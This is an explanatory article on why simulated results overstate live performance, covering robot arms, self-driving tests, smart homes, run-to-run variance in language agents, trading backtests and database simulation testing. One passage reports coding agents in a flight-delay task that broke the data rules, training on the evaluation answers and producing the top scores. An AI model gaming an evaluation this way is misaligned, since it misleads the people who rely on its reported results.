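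Hickok's simulator overestimated performance on the real robot. It is a digital twin of the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Five systems that had used no real data from this set-up attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm. Four were learned policies. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code for planning and placing, while one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, did the grasping.

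| System | Simulation | Real robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | −20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | −13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | −31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | −31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | −9 points |

The order is the same in both columns, so MMRV is again zero, though with so few systems and trials Hickok's 95% confidence interval reaches 0.169. Individual trials agreed much less well. Simulated and real outcomes for the same arrangement matched 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Of all 225 pairs, 57 passed in simulation and failed on the robot, and 10 did the reverse. This means that 45% of the 126 simulated passes failed on the robot. Chance explains some of these disagreements because each system ran each arrangement only once in each setting, but it would not make them so one-sided.

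Some of the causes were mundane. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of the nine real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger simulated objects to between 70% and 90% of their real size. The real arm stood in a room that was not in the training data.

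Another difference from ordinary use, which affected both columns equally, is that thinking time did not count towards the time limit. The simulator paused while the language model was thinking, and the real arm held still. An object on a conveyor belt would have kept moving during that time. The median real trial took the agent 197 seconds, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results. The company first tuned its simulated arms until they moved to within millimetres of the real ones when given the same commands. The figure describes a single model trained only on real data, so it presumably compares scores across tasks. If so, it shows that simulation can identify which tasks are hard for this model, but not that it can rank different models. The figure does not measure the same thing as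 the 0.911 for SimFoundry.

Hickok made a similar comparison of difficulty with two copies of GR00T N1.6, one trained and tested in simulation and the other on the real arm. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates correlated at 0.86. The two copies also failed in similar ways when they had to position an object relative to others. For both copies, most failures with familiar objects were inaccurate placements, while most failures with unfamiliar kinds of object came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp the right one. Overall success rates were 45% in simulation and 61% on the arm, but they are weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy because the copies were trained differently.

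### Why some simulators are too harsh and others too kind

The training data explain part of the pattern. Sato and colleagues found that policies trained on real demonstrations did worse in simulation than in reality. Hickok found the opposite for policies fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations. A policy tends to do better in the setting it learned from because the images and movements are familiar.

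The two studies differ in many other ways, but Ranawaka and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained versions of the same policies on real data, simulated data or both, and tested each version in both settings. These are the results for storing a marker in a drawer:

| Policy and training data | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0, real | 4% | 48% |
| π0, simulated | 16% | 4% |
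| π0, both | 40% | 80% |
| π0.5, real | 20% | 60% |
| π0.5, simulated | 60% | 20% |
| π0.5, both | 60% | 92% |

When trained on real data, π0.5 succeeded three times as often on the robot as in simulation. When it was trained on simulated data, the ratio was reversed. Across three tasks, both policies always scored lower in simulation than on the robot when trained on real data. When trained on simulated data, they scored higher in simulation in three of six cases. The policies therefore tended to do better in the setting their training data came from, though not always.

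A developer who used simulation to choose between the two single-source versions of π0.5 would pick the one that does worse on the robot. On this task, the correlation is 0.92 and the MMRV zero for the three policies trained on real data that Ranawaka and colleagues used in their main comparison, but 0.31 and 0.43 for the six versions in the table. The good rankings in all three studies come from comparing systems whose training data was either all real or all simulated. They are weak evidence that simulation can rank systems trained on real data against systems trained on simulated data, though developers often want to know whether adding simulated training data has helped.

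The details of the simulated scene also affect whether simulation overstates or understates real success. A simulated bin that is too heavy makes Hickok's task easier, and an object that slips too readily would make it harder. Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. This fits the overall results for those five systems, but it would be wrong for most of the policies in the other two studies.

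A policy that has mastered a task in simulation can still do much worse on a real robot. One of Ranawaka and colleagues' simulation-trained policies for a two-armed robot succeeded at throwing away a cup in 97% of simulated trials but in none of the real ones. Adding nine varied versions of the objects to the training raised the real success rate to 28% and left the simulated rate at 97%, which was already too close to the maximum to reflect the improvement.

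Better reconstruction can bring simulated results closer to real ones. Hickok cites a study in which carefully built objects and scenes gave a correlation of 0.90, against 0.51 for an automatic reconstruction with default settings. Ranawaka and colleagues also ran their policies in PolaRiS, a rival system, and found a much lower average correlation, about 0.31. PolaRiS's developers recommend first training policies a little on its simulated images, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step to test both systems without adaptation. Their comparison therefore applies only to policies that haven't been adapted to the simulator.

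### Simulators learned from video

Some researchers have replaced the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. This avoids measuring friction or building objects by hand. But the network mostly learns what usually happens, and a robot that reaches for a cup usually ends up holding it. Hickok cites evidence that released world models often predict success for actions that failed on a real robot. A model with this fault is least useful for evaluating actions that would fail, which are the most important ones to catch.

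Judging whether the policy succeeded adds another source of error, even if the predicted video is perfect. A physics engine records where each object is, so a program can check whether a cup is in a bowl. A video has no such record, so another model usually has to judge from the images. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 such judges on one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

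### Vehicles

A failed trial with a real car can be dangerous and expensive, so researchers have mostly used paired tests to learn which simulated failures to take seriously. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues searched in simulation for scenarios in which a self-driving car might behave unsafely, then ran some of them with a real car on a test track. They concluded that simulation was effective for choosing which scenarios to test on the track. Zhan and colleagues consider this the closest earlier work to their own because it compared the results of individual scenarios instead of averages.

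Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) compared a small physical car with its digital twin. Some results carried over, and in other cases the driving network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict the physical car's behaviour. But important differences remained even with a faithful twin, so they warned against testing only in simulation. Driving a small car on an indoor track also differs greatly from driving a full-sized one in traffic.

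Later work has tested whether a second simulator can replace some of the missing real tests. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators whose results on the same tests are pooled. For three lane-keeping networks, the pooled results had correlations of 0.59 to 0.94 with those from a digital twin. For all three, they were closer to the twin's results than either simulator's were alone. The twin was also a simulation, so this shows that two generic simulators can approximate a specific one. How well they predict a real car's behavior depends on how closely the twin matches the car.

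A related method searches for scenarios in which the driving software fails in both simulators. In one comparison, 99% of the failures it found counted as valid, against 62% and 46% for searches that used only one simulator. This helps engineers avoid spending time on failures caused by a single simulator's quirks. Here too, validity was judged by agreement between simulators, not by testing a real car.

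Making simulated images look more realistic does not reliably solve the problem either. Lambertenghi and Stocco used two kinds of neural network to make simulated road scenes more lifelike, and compared the results with matching real images. Which kind worked better depended on whether the task was to detect vehicles or keep to a lane. The usual measures of image quality did not consistently track how the driving software behaved, though measures tuned to each task did better. A conversion that blurs a lane marking, for instance, can make an image look more realistic to a person but cause a driving network to make mistakes.

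### Does a particular pass survive?

Correlations describe whole sets of policies, but someone about to release a system wants to know whether it will also pass in live use the tests it passed in simulation. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure this. SimVerity, the smart-home study by Zhan and colleagues, focuses on this question and measures the false clearance risk, which is the share of simulated passes that fail live.

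The main comparison used a public smart-home simulator and real lamps watched by a camera. A session counted only if a check first showed that the camera could reliably tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. Dusk and strong midday light ruled out some sessions. When evidence was missing or the camera had not passed the check, the method recorded no verdict, so that a missing measurement would not be counted as agreement.

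How many of the 240 simulated passes with lights failed in the real home depended on what counted as success:

| What had to be true | Failures among the 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The change shows as soon as the command reports completion | 240 |
| The home's software reports the new state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| The camera sees the new state at the chosen moment | 42 |
| The lamp reaches the new state after settling | 0 |

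The false clearance risk was 100%, 8%, 17.5% or zero for the same 240 actions. For a bedside lamp, most people would care only about the zero figure. The other three matter when a system acts on what it has just read, for example by starting the next step because a heater's plug supposedly switched off. When the check came within a quarter of a second, the camera caught failures only if the lamp was supposed to turn off.

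Some of these errors lasted far longer than any lamp takes to dim. When someone switched on a television by hand, the home's software kept reporting that it was off, for at least about 160 seconds in two well-measured cases. An agent relying on that report would have been wrong about the television for just as long.

Zhan and colleagues then asked whether they could predict the failures. They grouped earlier trials by the kind of check, the direction or stage of the action, and the route from command to device. If *k* of the *n* simulated passes in a group had failed live, they estimated the group's risk as:

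risk = (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

The added constants keep predictions for small groups from being exactly 0 or 1. With no failures in five trials, for example, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. The estimates were fixed in advance and tested on a route that had never been measured physically, in which opening or closing a door triggers a lamp. Where a group had no data of its own, the rate for a broader group was used.

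The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Prediction method | Three sessions in natural light | Eight sessions with controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by route and time of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
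| Table of past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Zhan and colleagues' risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting every pass gave the worst predictions in both sets. The risk estimates beat the rates by route in all 11 sessions, which Zhan and colleagues present as their main success. But the simple table of past delays did better than the risk estimates in seven of the eight sessions with controlled light. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorised delays work well while conditions stay the same and that a more general structure may help when they change, but three sessions in natural light are too few to settle this.

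The test is narrower than the headline suggests in two more ways. The passes on this route came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from the original simulator. Six of the eight controlled sessions also produced the same pattern of 12 outcomes, so the 96 trials provide much less independent evidence than 96 trials normally would.

The results depended heavily on the equipment. Two other sites produced no false clearances in the checks that could be made, over 200 trials in total. The relay switches there reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it, so there was no period in which the software could be wrong. However, the cameras at those sites could not time very short delays, so they might have missed brief failures like those seen in the first home.

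Zhan and colleagues also ran a second simulator on 160 of the light trials, all of which had passed in the first. Of these, 30 failed in front of the camera. The second simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second, too coarse for the fastest checks, so it produced results for only 120 trials. All 120 passed, including 21 that failed in front of the camera. The second simulator therefore detected none of the failures the first had missed. Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by leaving a quarter of the trials without a result.

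Agreement between simulators helped in the driving study because it served a different purpose there. The researchers wanted to discard failures that only one simulator produced, and comparing two simulators with different physics can expose false alarms in either one. In the smart home study, the errors were false passes, and both simulators left out the same short delay between a command and its visible effect. A second simulator can reveal a mistake that only the first one makes, but if both omit the same part of the real world, only a real-world measurement will show it.

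## How much of a measured difference is chance or selection?

Simulated and live scores would differ even if the simulator matched live use perfectly. Testers estimate each score from a limited number of runs, so two scores can differ by chance. Developers also tend to try many versions and keep the one with the best simulated score. Luck has usually raised that score a little, and the luck doesn't carry over to live use.

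### How uncertain is a gap?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 simulated trials and 14 of 20 live ones, a fall of 20 points. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.122, or 12.2 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 4. The robot may be far worse in live use, or there may be no gap at all. With 200 trials in each setting and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to a fall of between 12 and 28 points. Most robotics studies report success rates based on only about 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

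With the same number of trials, testing the same scenarios in simulation and in reality can measure the gap more precisely than testing different ones. If some scenarios are hard in both settings, comparing outcomes scenario by scenario removes that shared difficulty from the error. In Hickok's 225 paired trials with the SO-101 arm, 126 passed in simulation and 79 on the real arm, a drop of 21 percentage points. The margin of error is 9.0 points either way if the results are treated as two unrelated samples, and 6.6 if they are analysed as pairs. Without pairing, that improvement would take nearly twice as many trials. Both margins are somewhat too small, because five systems shared the same 45 arrangements of objects. Pairing doesn't reduce the margin if success in simulation is unrelated to success in reality.

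Running each scenario several times averages out chance differences between runs, but the result still depends on which scenarios were chosen. Running 20 scenarios eight times each gives a good estimate of the success rate on those 20, but it is not equivalent to 160 independent trials of how the system will handle new ones. If the system always passes half of the scenarios and always fails the rest, the repeats add no information about how it will do on the next scenario.

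Estimating a correlation reliably takes many policies, however many trials each policy gets. Sato and colleagues reported correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 over three policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still show a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time, and simulation would rank them correctly one time in six. Two high correlations are less likely to be luck than one, but both came from the same kinds of policy. The usual formula for a confidence interval divides by the square root of the number of policies minus three, so it sets no limits on the correlation when there are only three policies. Ranawaka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 over five policies in their fruit task, which gives an interval from about 0.51 to above 0.99.

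### Identical runs of language agents

Language agents vary between runs even when nothing about the test changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools, and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one.

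Within a set of ten identical runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the spread, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word, and one changed word can lead the agent to take different steps. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

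An average over many tasks can be fairly steady while the individual results are not. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an agent using the model GLM-5.1, all with the same setup. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9, but of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested an agent on 980 web-development tasks with and without a simulated user. The user stepped in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts were identical tests. Even at temperature zero, 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. In an expense-claim example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

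### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to describe an agent's success over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

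Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/45, or 98%, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. A benchmark score averages these values over all tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report large differences between the two measures:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
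| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE-preview would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The actual percentages are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

The relevant measure depends on whether someone can discard the failures. For a programmer who can test five patches and keep the one that works, it is pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A company whose agent issues refunds needs every attempt to be right, because each mistake reaches a customer. Using different measures in simulation and live use creates a gap even if the two settings are identical. If a team scored DeepSWE-preview by pass@5 in simulation and then gave it one attempt per task in live use, it would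 measure a fall of 18.5 points from the change of measure alone.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

For two systems with the same run-to-run standard deviation *σ*, the number of runs of each that will detect a true difference *d* about 80% of the time is roughly:

runs = 16 × *σ*² / *d*²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points for a full benchmark run. Detecting a two-point improvement therefore takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

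A test on a single task needs more runs because there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. The researchers scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times.

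The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of one pairing. With three runs of each, the weaker of two agents on the same model would have the higher average score 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula above, detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Ranking all three agents would take more, because the other gaps are smaller. A larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than a smaller one, a difference of more than seven standard errors, but the smaller model would still score higher in 28% of comparisons using one run of each.

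### Keeping the best score

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a support agent in 50 simulated conversations each, and every version has a true success rate of 70% both in simulation and in live use. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 80% in simulation and about 70% in live use.

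That ten-point fall can happen even if the simulator has no fault. Each version's score is an unbiased estimate, but the company chose the highest score, which is probably inflated by luck. With 100 versions instead of ten, the winner would average about 85%. With ten versions and 200 conversations for each, it would average about 75%. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new simulated conversations, where its expected score is 70%.

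When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true success rates vary among versions about as much as chance makes the scores vary, the winner will keep roughly half of its lead over the average version when tested again. In the flight task, the winner kept nearly all of its lead on other flights from the same year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of 100,000 flights. The median score on the unseen flights rose from 0.7412 to 0.7493. The set used for selection was large enough to measure each program precisely, so the team would mostly be picking better programs rather than luckier scores.

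But selecting on score also favours cheating. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores in the study. Five trained on the answers in the evaluation file. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, which would not work as intended if the program had to predict one flight at a time. Checking the rules before comparing scores keeps such runs from being selected.

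### The mathematics of backtest overfitting

Trading firms face an extreme version of this problem because a computer can test thousands of strategies on the same past prices. They often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, usually expressed per year. A strategy that does no better on average than the safe investment has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over *y* years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*.

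From this, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, derived the expected best result from *N* independent strategies without skill:

best Sharpe ratio ≈ *e*(*N*) / √*y*

*e*(*N*) = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, γ is about 0.577, and the plain e is about 2.718. With ten strategies and one year of data, the expected best ratio is 1.57, although every strategy has an expected ratio of zero on new data. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the expected best ratio falls to a chosen value *S*:

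minimum years ≈ (*e*(*N*) / *S*)² < 2 ln(*N*) / *S*²

For five years of data and a ratio of 1, the limit is about 45 strategies. With 45 independent tries, the expected best ratio is 1, and the chance of reaching it is a little under one half. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that going beyond the limit makes a spurious ratio of 1 almost guaranteed. The formula also assumes independent strategies, so 45 slight variations on one idea carry less risk. A backtest longer than the minimum can still be overfit, meaning the developer has fitted the strategy to accidents in the old data.

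Setting some data aside does not remove the effect of selection if the developer checks many versions against it. Estimating that effect requires knowing how many versions were tried, and Bailey and colleagues note that researchers and fund managers almost never report this number.

They also found that selecting strategies by backtest can worsen later results as well as waste effort. If prices tend to return to an earlier level, the strategy that gained most from a past movement may lose most when that movement reverses. In their simulations of such markets, the strategies with the best backtests tended to have the worst later results.

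In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of selection using random prices, on which no trading strategy could have any skill. Each test searched for the best settings for when in the month to trade, in which direction, and when to stop. Half of the tests searched 55,000 combinations each. Across 400 tests, the selected strategies had Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the prices used to choose them and about zero on new random prices. Because both sets of prices came from the same random process, selection accounts for the whole fall.

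### What happened to real strategies

Real markets supply new data, but their conditions change. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 algorithms that people had written on Quantopian, an online platform for developing trading programs. Each algorithm had at least six months of results from after its development. These results came from simulated trades on newer prices, not real orders, so the study can show how well an old backtest predicts a newer one, but not how simulated and live order handling differ.

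Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the algorithms' later performance, a correlation below 0.16. Overfitting is only part of the reason, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Over that period, chance would add a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the measured ratios. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them perfectly would explain only about 11% of the variation in results.

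The study's better evidence of overfitting is that algorithms that had been backtested more showed larger differences between backtest and later performance. A change in the market would not obviously hurt those algorithms more than others, though developers may also have run more backtests on weak ideas. The recorded counts understate how much developers searched. In a discussion of the paper on Quantopian's forum, one user reported 13 backtests for a contest entry but 562 across all of that user's algorithms, most of which were derived from one another. The winner of the platform's first contest described choosing stocks by searching online for those that had done best over the backtest period. The algorithm performed very well during the contest month, but its performance collapsed afterward.

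Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) summarises a study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of 215 strategies that investment banks were already selling. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live, and the median fall was 73%. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative Sharpe ratios after launch.

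The banks generally could not change a strategy's rules after launch, so later changes do not explain the fall. The "live" returns are those of a strategy's index after launch, not what investors earned. The study is therefore mostly about selection and changing markets, and cannot isolate the effect of placing real orders.

Selection alone could produce a fall of this size. By Bailey and colleagues' formula, a bank that tried about 300 independent versions, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, could expect the best to show 1.20 over 10.7 years. Nobody knows how many versions the banks tried. But the most complex strategies, which have more settings to adjust, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratios than the simplest, as we would expect from overfitting.

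### Could changing markets explain it?

The main rival explanation is that the strategies worked until conditions changed. Other investors may have copied them, for example, or a period that suited them may have ended. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* lists this kind of market adaptation as a possible cause alongside overfitting. The 2008 financial crisis is another obvious possible cause, so Suhonen and his co-authors also compared only the three years before and after each launch. MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62%. The crisis is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, but market conditions also differed between the shorter periods.

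Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, compared backtested and live returns, before transaction costs, for 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. With all strategies scaled to the same level of risk, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. When Liu measured each strategy against the average of others of the same type, such as those that buy recent winners, the backtests had almost no power to predict live returns. Liu concludes that the backtests mostly reflected good conditions for each type of strategy before launch.

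Both explanations fit the vanishing prediction, because an advantage found by chance would not help a strategy beat its peers either. The timing of launches is better evidence. Returns fell over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best conditions for their type than for those launched after the worst. This suggests that market conditions explain a good part of the fall, but selection may also contribute. If banks tend to launch a type of strategy after it has done well, they are selecting whole types on past luck. Liu also cites a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that returns on published trading strategies fell by about 43% after publication, mostly because of overfitting.

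The flight task separates the two effects more clearly. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the results on other flights from 2006 and then on flights from 2007. On the unseen 2006 flights, the programs that followed the rules beat the original program by 0.0280 on average, so their gains did not come only from fitting the evaluation data by chance. On the 2007 flights, the advantage fell to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original. The original program scored slightly higher on 2007 than on 2006, so the advantage did not shrink simply because 2007 was harder to predict. Much of the improvement was specific to 2006, which a test set of any size from that year could not have shown.

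## Does running the same code in test and live use remove the difference?

Chance, selection and changing conditions can make live results differ from simulated ones even when the program is the same. Often the program differs too, because one team writes the version for testing or training, another writes the version that serves customers, and the two calculate slightly different things. The usual remedy is to run the same code in both modes and change only its external connections. This removes differences between the two versions, but experience with databases, trading and machine learning shows that much can still go wrong.

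### How two versions drift apart

Felipe Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, describes how this happens with models that approve loans or detect fraud. Data scientists train the model on stored records, and engineers then rebuild its inputs, called features, inside the live service. A data scientist might define a feature as a customer's purchases over the last 30 days, while the live version covers only 15 days. Or the data scientist might take "transfers in the last day" to mean the past 24 hours, while the engineer counts from midnight, so the live feature would be zero for almost everyone just after midnight.

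Mistakes like these rarely cause a crash, because the model still returns a plausible score even when its input is wrong. Even if the two versions start out identical, engineers have to make every later correction twice, and sooner or later somebody forgets. Using a single version prevents these mismatches, and any bug that testers find in it is also in the program that customers will use.

The benefit has a precise limit. Let *f* be what a program calculates, and *c* the conditions it runs under: its inputs, the state it has stored, and the time at which each input arrives. The difference between live and test output then splits into two parts:

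*f*live(*c*live) − *f*test(*c*test) = [*f*live(*c*live) − *f*test(*c*live)] + [*f*test(*c*live) − *f*test(*c*test)]

The first bracket is the effect of different code under the same conditions, and the second is the effect of different conditions on the same code. Suppose a customer's 30-day purchase count is 12 in the training data. The live service uses data that are three days old, which would give a 30-day count of 10, but its code counts only 15 days and gives 5. The total difference is −7, of which −5 comes from the code and −2 from the old data. Sharing the code would remove only the −5, so the live count would still be 2 too low. If the program includes a model whose outputs vary by chance, the same split holds for expected values.

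If the two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel, sharing the code can make the total difference larger.

### Exchanging the surroundings

To share code, developers divide a program into a core and its connections. The core never reads the computer's clock, opens a network connection or writes to a disk directly. It makes these requests through a fixed interface, and something different answers them in each mode:

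| Connection | Live use | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The computer's clock | A simulated clock that can jump ahead |
| Network | Real messages between machines | A queue that can delay, drop or reorder messages |
| Storage | A real disk | Memory that the tester can corrupt on purpose |
| Data feed | Customers, sensors or an exchange | Recorded or generated data |
| Random numbers | A fresh source | A generator with a known starting value, or seed |

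The same code can behave differently in a test and in live use if it reads the computer's own clock. For example, a support chatbot's code might refuse refunds more than 30 days after an order. If it reads the computer's clock, a test that replays last year's conversations will refuse every refund. If it gets the date from the interface instead, the tester can supply the date of the original conversation.

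If the simulator controls every connection and the core is deterministic, the same seed always produces the same run, so developers can replay a rare failure. This method, called deterministic simulation testing, tests only the code on the core's side of the interface, because the simulator replaces everything on the other side.

### Databases: the strongest case for sharing

A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several machines and must give correct answers even if some of them crash or lose contact. Bugs may appear only after a rare sequence of failures, which makes them very hard to find on real machines.

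The developers of FoundationDB, a database used by Apple and Snowflake, built a simulator before they built the database. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the simulator runs a whole cluster of machines inside one single-threaded process, with drives that fill up, connections that fail and machines that come back after being presumed lost. The engineers competed to invent the nastiest failure, and the winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts off a random set of machines one by one and then reconnects them in a random order. They run tens of thousands of simulations every night, and estimate that all their runs so far are equivalent to about a trillion hours of processor time.

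Willison (2024) quotes a FoundationDB developer who recalled a time when the database had almost no bugs. Apple's CloudKit service ran it for more than half a million disk-years without any data corruption. No version of FoundationDB was built without simulation, but the history of one component provides something close to a comparison. Early versions relied on an outside program, ZooKeeper, to coordinate the machines. After tests with real failures exposed two bugs in ZooKeeper, the developers wrote a replacement that could run inside the simulator. They say nobody has reported a bug in the replacement in live use.

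FoundationDB's simulator cannot reliably detect slow performance or test third-party libraries, and several bugs arose because the operating system guaranteed less than the developers had believed. FoundationDB therefore also runs nightly performance tests on a real cluster and tests with failing hardware.

TigerBeetle, a newer database for financial accounts and transfers, follows the same approach. Its simulator, the VOPR, runs the production code for storage and for consensus, the procedure the machines use to agree on the order of transactions. TigerBeetle's *We put a distributed database in the browser* (2023) reports that the VOPR simulates 39 minutes of operation in 3.3 seconds.

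The simulator also allows checks that would use too many resources in live use. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that a live machine compares its log with the main machine's only when a periodic message arrives. In simulation, whenever a machine commits a request, the VOPR checks that any other machine that has committed it holds the same version. It also checks that the machines' stored data are identical byte for byte. Black-box tests, which check only the answers a database gives its users, could miss a disagreement between machines that hasn't yet affected an answer.

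### What outside testing still found

The testing company Jepsen published *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025), an examination of the TigerBeetle database that TigerBeetle had paid for. Jepsen ran the database on real clusters, sent it requests through its ordinary client software, and killed machines, cut connections, changed clocks and damaged files. The tests exposed seven kinds of crash, severe delays after a machine failed, and two errors in what the database returned. One error was minor and affected only a debugging feature that TigerBeetle had added for the tests. The other was a serious bug in ordinary queries, which often left out some or all of the correct results, even when every machine was healthy.

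The query bug is the most instructive because four of TigerBeetle's own fuzzers covered that part of the code. A fuzzer is a program that tests software with large amounts of generated input. TigerBeetle keeps a separate index for each searchable field, and each index lists matching transfers in order of time. To find transfers that match two fields, the database reads both lists together and skips entries that cannot be in both. Suppose one list contains transfers 2, 5, 9 and 14, and the other contains 9, 14 and 20. Because the second list starts at 9, the database can skip 2 and 5 in the first.

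After such a skip, a check meant to stop the database from reading the same part of an index twice could wrongly signal that the list had ended. The database then returned only the results it had found so far. In one of Kingsbury's examples, a query returned one transfer instead of nine.

TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* explains why each fuzzer missed this. Two of them never combined lists. The other two, including the VOPR, combined them, but only on data that made skipping unnecessary. They prepared their queries in advance and gave each transfer the values for exactly one query. The third query, for instance, looked for a code of 3, a value of 3,000 in a second field and 3,000,000 in a third. Every transfer with code 3 also had 3,000 in the second field, so the lists for those two fields were always the same.

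The developers had a sensible reason for this design, since it let the fuzzer check a query by counting the transfers it had created for that query, without a full model of how queries should work. Kingsbury did write a full model, based on the documentation. It was more than 1,600 lines long and predicted the exact result of almost every operation. Once TigerBeetle rewrote its fuzzer to generate random transfers and queries and check them against a detailed model, the fuzzer easily reproduced the bug. The simulator had been running the production query code all along, but its data differed from the data in live use.

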